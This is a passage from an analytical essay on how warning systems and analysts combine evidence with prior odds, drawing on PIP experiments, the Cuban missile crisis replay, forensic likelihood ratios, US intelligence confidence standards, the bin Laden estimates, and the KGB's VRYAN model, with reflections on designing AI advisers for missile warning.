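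### More certain, but more accurate?

PIP's greater certainty is an advantage only if the evidence justified it, and the 1966 experiment could not show that it did. The wars were fictional, and nobody knew how often such reports precede a war. Edwards acknowledges that without an objective standard he could not tell which group was least biased. PIP also leaned more towards peace than the other groups did. When the students who revised odds finished at their starting point of 5 to 1 for peace, PIP finished at about 12 to 1.

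A smaller study in the same report, Lawrence Phillips's doctoral work, provides better evidence because its questions had known answers. Six editors of a student newspaper judged whether each of 30 pairs of letters appeared more often at the beginning or the end of words in their own editorials. A computer had counted the true frequencies. The editors then saw ten pairs drawn from either a bag of beginnings or a bag of endings, and estimated the odds that the pairs came from one bag rather than the other. When Phillips combined the editors' likelihood ratios using Bayes' theorem, the results were roughly as extreme as they should have been. The editors' own estimates of the odds were much worse.

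This study also shows that individuals contradict their own readings of the evidence, because the same people did both tasks. The main experiment does not show this, since different students judged the ratios and the odds. But the letter task suited PIP perfectly, because a coin toss chose the bag, so the prior was exactly 50%, and each draw was independent of the last.

Other researchers' tests of the same idea gave mixed results. Fischer and colleagues describe a simulation in which people had to infer the target of a bombing raid from where the bombs fell. PIP gave the true target a probability 20 to 30 percentage points higher than unaided judgement did. In a more complicated version, PIP did slightly worse than unaided judgement, according to Edwards.

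Three experiments at Ohio State University came closer to a working command post. Southard, Schum and Briggs (1964), in *An Application of Bayes Theorem as a Hypothesis-Selection Aid*, had an eight-man team assess threats from an imaginary aggressor. In half the trials, the commander saw probabilities calculated by a computer. His estimates were somewhat better in those trials, especially when the team was busy, but chance could explain the overall difference. This arrangement is the most like an AI adviser because the commander could ignore the computer.

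In the first of two experiments in *The Influence of Experience and Input Information Fidelity upon Posterior Probability Estimation*, Schum, Goldstein and Southard (1965) found no significant overall difference between the probabilities that people and the computer gave to the correct hypothesis, but the computer ranked it first more often. In both experiments, people were more confident than the data justified, especially when the researchers varied the quality of the information.

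That is the opposite of the conservatism PIP was meant to correct. It doesn't weaken the case for the machine, because a correct calculation would fix either error, but more extreme odds aren't evidence of a better system.

### Will the evidence swamp the prior?

Edwards was not much worried about the prior because he expected incoming information to outweigh it very quickly, perhaps within five minutes. In his view, designers could choose it arbitrarily as long as it was not too close to 0 or 1.

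For rare attacks, the starting odds are very close to 0. Edwards's scenarios began with odds of 5 to 1 for peace against each of five wars, which together put the chance of war within 30 days at 50%. Getting from one in a million to an even chance takes about twenty independent reports, each twice as probable before an attack as at other times, and no evidence against an attack. PIP's students gave a likelihood ratio of 2 or more, in either direction, in only about 2% of their judgements, or roughly one report per war in each 60-report scenario.

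Strong sensor evidence can outweigh even a very low prior. In the running example, two independent alarms imply at least a 99% chance of attack, both in calm times and in a crisis. But this result requires the sensors to be independent. Edwards thought designers could often ignore dependence, especially between technical sensors such as radars and warning satellites. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which came from shared computers, show how risky it is to ignore it. Allowing for even a rare shared fault can lower the estimate to 9% in calm times while leaving it at 99% in a crisis, so the choice of prior is decisive again.

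Dependence between pieces of evidence can also make the machine less accurate than unaided people. In an experiment by Domas and Peterson that Fischer and colleagues review, some of the data repeated the same information. PIP multiplied the repeated items as though they were new and gave excessive probabilities, while people's intuitive estimates were closer to correct. Other researchers had people sort related items into bundles and judge one ratio per bundle. This did no better than intuition with six items, but substantially better with more. But the researchers had told people where to look for the connections, and finding them may be the hardest part in a real crisis.

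PIP's other safeguard was the commander, who could overrule the odds if they looked absurd given what he knew of the enemy. This reintroduces strategic plausibility after the calculation. Edwards admitted that it might be hard to distinguish the commander's contribution from that of the intelligence reports, which had already gone into the odds. A commander who sees only "91%" cannot tell whether it already reflects his objection. But Edwards suggested that for an abstract question, such as whether an attack is under way, it might help to display some of the information behind the system's opinion alongside the opinion.

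### Replaying the Cuban missile crisis

The CIA began testing the method on real intelligence in 1967. In *A Theorem for Prediction*, the analyst Jack Zlotnick describes a replay of the months before the Cuban missile crisis. Analysts compared two hypotheses, that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba and that it would not. They set the starting odds for January 1962 at 10 to 1 against missiles, then judged a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence.

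They also rated how reliable the reports were, and raised each ratio to the power of that rating. For example, one report quoted a Cuban, perhaps Che Guevara, who compared NATO's bases to a belt around the Soviet Union and said that in September Cuba would be the belt's "buckle". The analysts grouped this with similar hints and judged them 1.5 times as probable if missiles were coming. They gave the hints a reliability of 0.5, so together the hints multiplied the odds by only about 1.2.

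By mid-September the odds were 3 to 1 against missiles, matching the official estimate published then. By the end of the first week of October they were even, about a week before American leaders learned that the missiles were there. Fischer and colleagues think PIP might have given significantly earlier warning. That is possible, but the analysts were working in 1967 and knew the missiles had been found, although they tried hard to judge the evidence as it had looked in 1962.

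The result also depended heavily on the starting odds. The odds moved from 10 to 1 against to even, so nine months of intense intelligence collection had a combined likelihood ratio of about 10. On the same evidence, an analyst who began at 100 to 1 against would have finished at 10 to 1 against. Zlotnick recognised this problem and expected it to be common, because many reports concern the same few events and analysts have to merge them to avoid double counting. He wrote that perhaps the best an analyst could do was to say how far the evidence had shifted the odds since the start. Although he supported combination, this amounts to reporting the likelihood ratio separately.

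### Why the trials faded

Further trials turned up problems that multiplication could not solve. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, lists several of them:

- Evidence ages. A Soviet assurance given in July says less about Soviet policy in October, but the computer keeps its full weight unless someone reduces it.
- Some evidence is a cause instead of a symptom. President Kennedy's public warnings against putting missiles in Cuba were more probable if missiles were coming, so a mechanical analyst would raise the odds. Kennedy presumably hoped the warnings would lower them.
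- Analysts doubt a report because they doubt the hypothesis. Cuban refugees who described missiles seemed unreliable largely because Soviet missiles in Cuba seemed implausible.

The first problem is serious for rare attacks because a warning system runs for years. Suppose a quiet day is 1% less likely when an attack is coming. A computer that updated its running odds of an attack after every quiet day would cut those odds by a factor of about 23,000 over a thousand quiet days, even though last year's quiet days are weak evidence of what will happen tomorrow.

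Analysts in the 1967 trial used a sensible remedy for the refugee reports. They estimated only how much more probable such unconfirmed reports would be if missiles were coming, without asking whether the reports were true. Zlotnick fairly points out that traditional analysis has the same problems. He also concedes that much of the difficulty in intelligence lies in judging individual items, which people must still do when they use Bayes' theorem.

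CIA analysts later applied the method to other crises, and the agency produced a handbook on it in 1975. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, a CIA paper on three such projects, calls its study of the Middle East the most complex and the least satisfying. Fischer and colleagues report that the agency's interest faded after the early trials and revived in the mid-1970s.

No single failure seems to have ended the work. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes a related experiment in which the Defense Intelligence Agency began putting percentages on its judgements in 1976. Only 128 of 750 readers replied to a survey, but most of those who did liked the percentages. The practice faded as the officials who had pushed for it left. Some analysts feared that the numbers looked more precise than they were, and the agency did not consistently track whether its judgements came true. A CIA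 employee who took a course on such methods returned to an office that had no interest in using them.

Decisions and Designs, the company where Kelly worked, built a computer model closer to a modern warning system. It continuously combined 120 indicators of threat into probabilities for several hostile actions. Analysts at a major military headquarters tried it and were also uncomfortable with its exact probabilities. Fischer and colleagues could not say whether the analysts distrusted the model or missed the flexibility that vague words had given them.

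Two analysts at another agency had jointly written that a ceasefire "could be broken in the next week", but one meant a 30% chance and the other 80%. Such vagueness is a reason to use numbers, whether the evidence is combined or reported separately. Fischer and colleagues concluded that nobody could say whether decision aids such as PIP had improved real decisions. Two of the three authors had a stake in the method's success, which makes the admission more credible.

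### Models of nuclear-attack signals

*Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) modelled the sensors, communication links and computers used for American nuclear warning as one system. The choice between policies such as launching under attack and waiting for an impact depends partly on how reliable that system's information is.

Ten years later, she and Paul Fischbeck studied the signals in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*. Their questions include how to treat uncertainty about the probabilities and whether it should affect decisions that risk an accidental nuclear attack.

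In the running example, suppose analysts cannot agree whether the prior is one in a million or one in a thousand, and consider the two equally credible. After an alarm, the chance of attack is 1% under the lower prior and 91% under the higher one. The combined chance is 83%, not the 46% a hurried official might get by averaging the two. An alarm is about 11 times more probable if the higher prior is right, so it makes the higher prior more credible.

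Few people would do that calculation correctly under pressure, which is a good argument for letting the computer do it. But an official shown only "83%" would not see the disagreement over priors that produced it. The figure would rise to 91% or fall to 1% if someone could establish which prior was right, and an official who knew that might spend a minute trying to find out.

*Fusion of Intelligence Information* (Paté-Cornell, 2002) applied the same mathematics to terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It separates the problem of getting agencies to share information from the problem of merging that information once it arrives. Bayes' theorem helps only with merging. In 1995, for example, Russian radar operators could not have used any formula to take account of the Norwegian letter about a research rocket if the letter never reached them.

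She also warns that people have sometimes misunderstood the error rates that go into the calculation. A "false-alarm rate" could mean the share of attack-free periods with an alarm (0.01% in the running example) or the share of alarms that are false (99% in calm times). A machine given the wrong rate will still combine the evidence quickly and consistently, but its result will be wrong.

### From PIP to AI fusion

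Current proposals go further than Edwards did, because AI can judge the evidence as well as combine it. Examples include the Pentagon's planned engine for space and missile threats and Chinese work on sensor fusion.

Speed is a stronger argument for these systems than it was for PIP. A student in Edwards's experiment typically took 80 to 90 minutes to judge 60 reports, partly because each report stayed on the screen for at least a minute, and the multiplication took almost none of that time. The Pentagon wants results within five seconds, which is too fast for people to judge each ratio. Engineers would have to calculate the ratios in advance, as they can for some sensors, or let a model judge them.

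Designers could hand that task to a model and keep PIP's structure. They could have one AI model judge each report without seeing the running total, store every ratio, and multiply the ratios with a simple program that anyone can check. The errors in these judgments would probably be correlated, and a model trained on news and history would have built-in assumptions about the adversary, much as Edwards's experts did. But an analyst could still find the ratio that most affected the result and challenge it.

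A single network trained to turn raw data directly into a score provides no such record, and its designers may not know what prior it has learned. A system could supply the transparent reasoning the Pentagon asks for without calculating a likelihood ratio.

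## What is the case for reporting them separately?

Edwards's experts judged likelihood ratios, and a computer multiplied them into running odds for the commander. A forensic scientist who follows European guidance only judges the likelihood ratio, reporting how strongly a bloodstain, for example, supports one account of events over another. The judge or jury then weighs that alongside everything else they have heard. American intelligence analysts divide their findings differently, reporting the probability of an event separately from their confidence in the basis for that probability.

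### Why forensic experts stop at the likelihood ratio

A guideline approved in 2015 by the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) tells forensic experts to consider at least two competing accounts, usually the prosecution's and the defence's. They report the likelihood ratio of the laboratory findings, but not how probable each account is.

The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes a plan for nearly sixty laboratories to report this way, as the institute has done since 2010. Many examiners elsewhere do not. According to *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*, they often report an "identification" or a "probable identification", which are posteriors.

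Supporters of the division argue first that experts should stay within their competence. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the "Degree of Force"* points out that the prior odds depend on all the information outside the expert's evidence, so a pathologist who estimates them is no longer doing pathology. Supporters also argue that the expert lacks the authority to decide the case, because the law gives the verdict to the court. And if an expert's conclusion already reflects a confession, a jury that hears the same confession may count it twice.

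Unlike a posterior, a likelihood ratio can also be reused when the prior odds are different. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives the example of a cartridge whose marks are 10,000 times more probable if a particular gun fired it. If police found that gun by searching a database of 100,000 equally likely guns, the odds that it is the right one are only about 1 to 10. If they had started with ten equally likely guns, the probability would be 99.9%. The examiner's work is the same in both cases, but a report of "probably this gun" would also depend on how many guns police started with.

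The argument from competence applies well to missile warning, since the engineers who understand an infrared sensor are seldom experts on the adversary's leadership. The argument from authority applies less well, because a jury hears the rest of the evidence over days or weeks and needs no written prior, while a president has minutes and gets much of his picture of the adversary from the same government that runs the sensors. The forensic reasons therefore support having different people supply the two figures, but not leaving the prior out.

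### Writing down expectations first

ENFSI asks experts to do a pre-assessment before they look at the evidence. They list the main possible findings and estimate how probable each would be under each account, at least to the nearest factor of ten. An expert who says that the findings fit the prosecution's account is more believable if they wrote down their expectations beforehand. If the expert already knows the results, ENFSI suggests that a colleague who has not seen them make the estimates.

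In one of ENFSI's examples, a man is accused of kicking in a double-glazed window. The expert expects whoever did it to have many glass fragments from both panes on their clothes, but finds only two on the man's clothes, both matching the same pane. It would be misleading to report only how well those fragments match the pane and leave out the question of whether he broke the window. The match might be excellent even though the shortage of glass counts against his having done it.

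In Petrov's case, a report that the five objects were very probably missiles would likewise have left out how badly they fitted a massive attack. For missile warning, specialists could do the pre-assessment in peacetime by writing down how probable five, fifty or five hundred tracks would be under each kind of attack and each known kind of false alarm. An AI adviser could then look up the figures in seconds.

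The alternative account needs as much care as the main one. ENFSI warns that a vague defence account such as "he has nothing to do with it" might make the ratio as large as possible. In missile warning, comparing an attack only with random sensor noise would have the same effect, because it ignores faulty chips, test data and sunlight on clouds. For the same reason, raw findings are not enough. In a 2010 statement that Biedermann and colleagues quote, ENFSI cautioned that "reporting results of analysis alone may be misleading". A separate report has to include an evaluation of the sensor data, which requires some knowledge of the circumstances.

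### Keeping the context from the examiner

Separate figures are of little use if the person who judges the evidence has already been swayed by the prior. In 2006 the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues tested for this kind of influence in five experienced fingerprint examiners. Without saying so, they gave each examiner a pair of prints that he or she had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague told the examiner that the pair came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly identified a man, then asked the examiner to ignore that and judge the prints. Three of the five now said the prints did not match, one said there was not enough information, and one stuck to the original answer.

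Five people is a very small sample, and examiners also contradict themselves without prompting. In a follow-up, six examiners made 48 judgements, some of them on prints with no misleading story. Six judgements changed, including two on prints without a story, so some of the inconsistency was ordinary error.

In 2011 Dror and Greg Hampikian, a DNA specialist, gave 17 analysts the data from a mixed DNA sample in a real rape case. The original analysts knew that one suspect had implicated another man, and they had concluded that this man could not be excluded as a contributor. Of the 17, who did not have that background, one agreed, four called the sample inconclusive and twelve excluded him. The comparison is imperfect because laboratories interpret mixtures differently, but it is hard to believe that the background had no effect.

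The forensic remedy is sequential unmasking, which a group led by the biologist Dan Krane proposed for DNA work in 2008. The analyst first interprets the sample from the crime scene and records the result, and only then sees the suspect's profile. Later versions for other kinds of evidence let examiners revise their first reading within limits if they record the change. In Edwards's 1966 experiment, people who could see the running odds gave weaker ratios, which suggests the same precaution.

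Sequential unmasking would suit an AI adviser better than a duty officer, because engineers can control what a model receives, but nobody can stop an officer from reading the news before a shift. A computer can also record a first reading with no noticeable delay. However, the model's training may still have given it opinions about the adversary.

The harder problem is deciding what to withhold from whoever judges the sensor data. Anyone judging the radar track of January 1995 needed to know about Norway's letter, because it made such a track likely even without an attack. A scheduled exercise, the sun's position and a recent computer fault matter for the same reason. The state of diplomatic relations mostly belongs in the prior, though a crisis can also change the false-alarm rate. Someone would have to sort this information in advance, and wrongly withholding or including an item would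 distort the likelihood ratio.

### What readers make of a likelihood ratio

The most serious practical objection is that people do not understand likelihood ratios. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, reviewed 17 papers that tested this on jurors, students and others. In many of the studies, researchers asked people for their odds before and after the expert's report, then divided the second by the first to find the ratio people had in effect used. This was nearly always far smaller than the ratio the expert reported. A reported ratio of one million often changed the typical person's odds by a factor of less than ten.

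People may also fail to distinguish one large ratio from another. In a 2013 experiment by Martire and colleagues, a ratio of 450 swayed people more than a ratio of 4.5 did, but a ratio of 495,000 swayed them no more than 450. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people divide ratios into "small" and "large", with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. If officials do this too, one alarm (a ratio of 9,900) and two independent alarms (98 million) will seem about equally strong to them, even though in calm times one alarm means a 1% chance of attack and two mean a 99% chance.

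Some of the discounting is an artefact of how the studies were designed. People who can answer only in whole percentages from 1 to 99 cannot express a change in the odds larger than a factor of 9,801. Several studies also measured belief in guilt, which a matching footprint does not prove. Some discounting is also wise, because the reported figure often leaves out laboratory error. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in a thousand cases, the true ratio cannot exceed about a thousand. Thompson and Newman found in 2015 that people gave the same ratio more weight when it came from DNA than from footwear, which may reflect a reasonable doubt about footwear. None of this explains a factor of less than ten for good DNA evidence.

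The opposite mistake is the prosecutor's fallacy, mistaking the likelihood ratio for the posterior odds. An official who made it would read "9,900 times more probable if there is an attack" as odds of 9,900 to 1 that there is one. Thompson and Newman showed people two statements that commit this fallacy. Among people given a numerical likelihood ratio, 86% accepted at least one statement as correct, compared with 26% of those given only words, such as "moderately strong support". Morrison and colleagues suspect that many people agreed with the statements because the wording resembled what they had just read.

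The fallacy is less common when researchers infer it from people's own estimates. In a 2025 experiment by Thompson and colleagues, participants watched a video of an expert, and some also heard an explanation of likelihood ratios. Some answers were ambiguous, because the fallacy and the correct calculation give the same result when a person's prior odds are even. Excluding these, 17% of people committed the fallacy without the explanation and 13% with it. Only 2 of 272 people updated correctly without the explanation, and 7 of 232 with it.

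Describing the strength of evidence in words avoids some of these errors but causes others. Martire and colleagues found in 2014 that when an expert reported "weak or limited" support for guilt, 64% of people treated it as evidence of innocence. When the expert gave a number instead, 13% did. On ENFSI's sample scale, the alarm in the running example would offer "strong support" for an attack. An official who heard that phrase in calm times would probably not guess that the chance of an attack was 1%.

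Morrison and colleagues conclude that the research does not yet show which format is best, but they still favour likelihood ratios because they consider the alternatives illogical. Their argument is fair in a courtroom, where the expert should not give a posterior. It is weaker in a warning centre, where a misread separate report could do more harm than a combined figure with a questionable prior. The experiments do show that an official should not have to multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio without help.

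### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

Lund and Iyer (2017), statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, raise a more fundamental objection in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. They argue that Bayes' theorem is a rule for updating one's own prior odds with one's own likelihood ratio, and that it gives a juror no basis for multiplying their prior odds by an expert's ratio.

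The two ratios can differ even if the expert and the juror agree about every laboratory fact. Guilt and innocence, like "attack", are composite hypotheses, and the expert doesn't know how much weight the juror gives to each possible story.

In the crisis calculation for Petrov's five tracks, an official who expects 30% of attacks to be small should put the chance of attack at 75%. If the official instead uses the ratio of an adviser who assumes 1%, the result is 11%, and the official has unknowingly adopted the adviser's theory of American strategy.

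Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, call the objection a straw man. They write that no one has ever recommended that jurors substitute the expert's ratio for their own. The expert explains the figure, opposing lawyers question it, and the jurors accept, reject or adjust it. They agree that experts should show how the ratio changes under different assumptions, and say this is already normal practice.

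Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, defend the likelihood ratio with an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. The evidence has probability x if the prosecution is right and y if the defence is right, and the argument assumes that the value of the evidence depends only on x and y. An irrelevant fact, such as the result of a coin toss, has the same probability θ whoever is right, so the evidence and the fact together have probabilities θx and θy. Adding an irrelevant fact should not change the value of the evidence, so the value must be the same for (θx, θy) as for (x, y), whatever θ is. Only a function of x/y, the likelihood ratio, has that property.

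The proof is a good reason to use the ratio as the measure of evidence, but it does not answer Lund and Iyer's complaint that people disagree about x and y, because it takes both as given. Experts' estimates can also be poor. Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting examiners estimated how common various features were and were wrong by 20 percentage points on average. Those examiners were estimating things that somebody could count, unlike the probability of five tracks in a real attack.

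In court, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both want experts to explain their assumptions. A warning centre has no time for cross-examination, so Lund and Iyer's objection is stronger there. Officials could question the adviser's assumptions in peacetime, and the adviser could report a ratio for each kind of attack and let the official decide how much weight to give each kind. Lund and Iyer recommend showing the range of ratios that different reasonable assumptions produce.

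### Likelihood and confidence in American intelligence

American intelligence agencies work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in its present form in 2015. Analysts must state how likely an event is, using a set scale of terms, and explain how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. If they use a label such as "high confidence", they may not put it in the same sentence as the likelihood. Two later technical amendments did not change these rules.

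Intelligence reports separate likelihood from confidence, which is different from separating sensor evidence from the prior. The likelihood is already a posterior, because analysts reach it by combining new reports with what they believed before. The confidence level describes how solid the basis for that judgement is. An analyst could write "There is almost no chance that an attack is under way" and then "We have high confidence in this judgement", and the reader would still not know whether the sensors had detected anything.

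The scale could not express the prior anyway, because its lowest band, "almost no chance" or "remote", runs from 1% to 5%, and priors of one in a million and one in a thousand both fall below it. In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013) complain that a "remote" risk of nuclear attack could mean one in ten or one in a million.

Another rule in the directive comes closer to requiring separate reporting. Analysts must distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions, state any assumption their argument depends on, and explain what follows if it is wrong. An analyst who applied this rule to a missile alarm would have to state their prior probability of an attack.

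Even the simpler division between likelihood and confidence has confused people. A National Intelligence University study, which ODNI (2024) released five years after the research for it ended, describes how senior readers complained about reports that gave a probability and a confidence level together. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered separate statements in the president's daily briefing and some other reports, and this became the 2015 rule. The confusion continued. Agencies defined the levels differently, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The study lists four options for colleagues to consider: reinforce the levels, refine them, replace them or do nothing.

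Part of the trouble is that the same things, such as the quality of the sources, affect both judgements. The study treats "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" as nonsensical if the analyst has low confidence in it. But in 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, gave President Bush a judgement of nearly that form about a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Hayden was sure that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, since it was hard to see what else it could be. His analysts could not find the other parts of such a programme, though, so he reported this judgement with low confidence. Bush replied that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, and decided not to strike.

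In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser use this case to argue that "confidence" merges three things: how far the conclusion rests on evidence about the case instead of on prior beliefs, how much reasonable analysts disagree, and how much new information might change the estimate. Hayden was reporting the first, which is as close as intelligence practice comes to separating evidence from the prior. His report seems to have affected President Bush's decision, though Bush also had time to wait, because analysts thought the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon.

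### From bin Laden's compound to a missile alarm

In the spring of 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him different estimates of the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The leader of the CIA team tracking bin Laden said 95%. Most people said about 80%, Michael Morell of the CIA said 60%, and some said 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on fifty-fifty.

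Morell thought that everyone had seen the same intelligence and that their past experience explained the differences. Officers who hunted terrorists had recently succeeded, while he remembered the mistaken reports of Iraqi weapons. If so, the advisers disagreed mainly about the prior or about how far to trust this kind of evidence. A probability of 95% is odds of 19 to 1, and 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1, so if Morell and the team leader read the evidence identically, their starting odds must have differed by a factor of about 13. Obama could not tell from their percentages whether that was the reason. The lowest estimate came from a "red team" whose job was to be sceptical, so it deserved less weight than the others.

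Friedman and Zeckhauser think analysts should have given Obama one figure. If he considered estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% equally credible, the sensible figure was their average, 69%. They argue that a range makes no difference to someone who has to choose now, because it always implies a single probability. Whether to wait does matter, so they propose that confidence should mean how far the estimate might move in a given time, which they call its responsiveness.

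They give three imaginary reports that all put the chance that bin Laden is there at 70%. In the first, analysts have run out of ways to learn more, and in a month the figure is equally likely to be 60%, 70% or 80%. In the second, there is a 5% chance of learning that he is definitely elsewhere, a 75% chance that the figure rises to 80%, and a 20% chance that it falls to 50%. In the third, there is a 35% chance of proving that he is there, a 15% chance of proving that he isn't, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. Weighted by their chances, the future estimates must average 70% in each case, because analysts who expected their estimate to rise should raise it now. But waiting is worth much more in the third case than in the first.

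The same calculation works for a missile alarm. Suppose one detector has sounded and the second, independent one will report in a few minutes.

| Situation | Estimate now | If the second detector also alarms | If it stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1% | 99% (a 1% chance of this) | 0.01% (a 99% chance) |
| Crisis | 91% | over 99.9% (a 90% chance) | 9% (a 10% chance) |

The last row shows a one-in-ten chance that waiting a few minutes will lower the estimate to 9%, but an official who sees only "91%" may feel that the matter is nearly settled. An adviser that kept only the combined figure could not calculate that chance, because it depends on the likelihood ratios for the second detector as well as the current posterior.

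Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether professionals would use such information. They gave 223 officers and officials at the National War College in Washington short descriptions of a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a terrorist threat to air travel. They varied the stated probability by 15 percentage points, and separately varied the reliability of the evidence, the disagreement among analysts and the chance that further study would change the estimate. Each of these four factors affected at least two of the four judgements participants made about the decision. The chance that further study would change the estimate had its largest effect on whether participants wanted to wait.

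Even when further study was unlikely to help, participants supported delay more if the analysts disagreed (an average of 5.0 on a seven-point scale) than if they agreed (4.3). This is encouraging evidence that officials can take in several findings about uncertainty at once. It doesn't show that they can combine them correctly, and no participant faced a ten-minute deadline.

### Grading the source and the information

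Military intelligence has an older system for reporting two judgements separately. The Admiralty code, which NATO countries still use in various forms, gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source, from A (reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number for the credibility of the information, from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean the rater cannot judge. A report might get B5 if a usually truthful agent tells an unlikely story, or E1 if other sources confirm a known liar's story.

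In practice, raters tend to give matching grades for reliability and credibility. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied reports from an American army exercise and found that most received the same level on both scales, such as B2. Some correlation is expected, because reliable sources tend to supply accurate information. But if raters copy one grade from the other, the second grade adds no information. Samet (1975) asked army officers what the grades meant as probabilities. The credibility grade influenced them much more than the reliability grade, they disagreed widely about the probabilities, and many did not treat the two scales as independent.

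The definitions make the problem worse because, under common versions of the code, information is more credible if it is logical and agrees with what analysts already know. Irwin and Mandel (2019) criticise the scales for combining several such qualities in a single grade. Agreement with what analysts already know depends partly on the prior, so a true report of something unexpected gets a poor grade because it was unexpected. An analyst who discounts the report for its poor grade, and again because the event seems implausible, has used the prior twice. Before October 1962, analysts treated Cuban refugees' accounts of Soviet missiles in much this way. A separate report on a missile alarm could have the same defect if the grade for the sensor data depended partly on whether an attack made sense.

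Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, tries to separate the steps of reasoning more thoroughly. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and marks how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. Items that fit every hypothesis equally well don't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Each row is a rough likelihood judgement, but the table has no place for the prior unless the analyst enters it as another item of evidence.

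Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested the method on 50 intelligence analysts, about half of whom had just learned it. The analysts had to estimate which of four invented tribes a person belonged to, given how common each tribe was and which traits its members had. Those who used the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of the other analysts. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that the trained analysts skipped some of the steps, and found mixed evidence that the method reduced bias.

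Simple arithmetic helped much more. Many analysts had given the four tribes probabilities that did not add up to 100%. When Mandel and colleagues corrected this and then averaged the analysts' answers, the typical error fell by 61%.

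## Can an AI estimate an adversary's intent?

Someone must estimate how likely the adversary was to attack before the sensor evidence came in, because every posterior depends on this prior and a separate report has to state it. In 1979 the Soviet Union gave part of this task to a computer.

### The KGB's computer model

The fullest public account of the Soviet model is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review that the American government partly declassified in 2015. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, called the program VRYAN, an acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It tracked the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power.

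The program reportedly held about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data. The Board did not know the individual items but heard that they reflected the factors Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labour and currency reserves. The program set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power relative to it.

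| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable safety margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score in 1984 |
| 40 | Below this, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders they could not guarantee the country's security |

The Politburo, the Soviet leadership, reportedly received the results every month. But the score measured relative strength, and KGB analysts treated it as a warning of attack only because they assumed that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. That assumption was weak, because the United States had been much further ahead in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons, and had not attacked. Better data on Soviet currency reserves could not have corrected this mistake.

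The Board also describes the program as a way to tell when Soviet weakness might justify a pre-emptive Soviet attack. If leaders used it this way, a falling score would have made war more likely whatever the Americans intended. The Board found no sign that the score was part of any military plan and could not tell how much it influenced the Politburo. It suspected that the leaders, nearly all of them engineers by training, found a number persuasive.

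In *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA history, Fischer (1997) writes that in early 1981 the KGB used a computer program, presumably this one, to conclude that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. He thinks the Politburo reacted to this long-range forecast as though the danger were immediate.

### Reports written to order

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of its officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. He ordered Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for signs of it. Officers had to watch blood banks, the flow of money on Wall Street and the movement of rare paintings. By February 1983, officers in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new.

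*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, relays the account of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain. He said that officers abroad had to send alarming information even if they doubted it, and that headquarters, alarmed by their reports, demanded more. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, none of the political officers in London working on RYAN believed an attack was imminent, and two of them complained to their chief.

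A report that an officer would send whether or not an attack was coming has a likelihood ratio of 1. If headquarters instead treats each report as twice as likely when an attack is coming, ten reports multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise a prior of one in a thousand to a 51% chance of attack, without any real evidence. An AI that summarised the same reports would make the same mistake unless someone told it why officers wrote them. If it also chose what to collect next, it could repeat the cycle of requesting reports and counting them as evidence much faster than the KGB did.

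The KGB was aware of some of the problems. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks between East German intelligence, whose foreign branch Wolf led, and KGB experts. They planned to withhold the list of indicators from field officers, partly to avoid boilerplate reports. Major General Shapkin of the KGB also pointed out that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always on high alert, so a surprise attack might not require most of the preparations on the list.

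Shapkin therefore wanted to list only preparations that an attacker could not do without. This was a good idea, because the absence of a step is strong evidence against an attack only if the step is indispensable. The catalogue still ran to 292 indicators. Unlike the data in the computer model, these apparently had no numerical weights, and Fischer found no record of how many would have amounted to a warning.

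### Forecasting scores and very rare events

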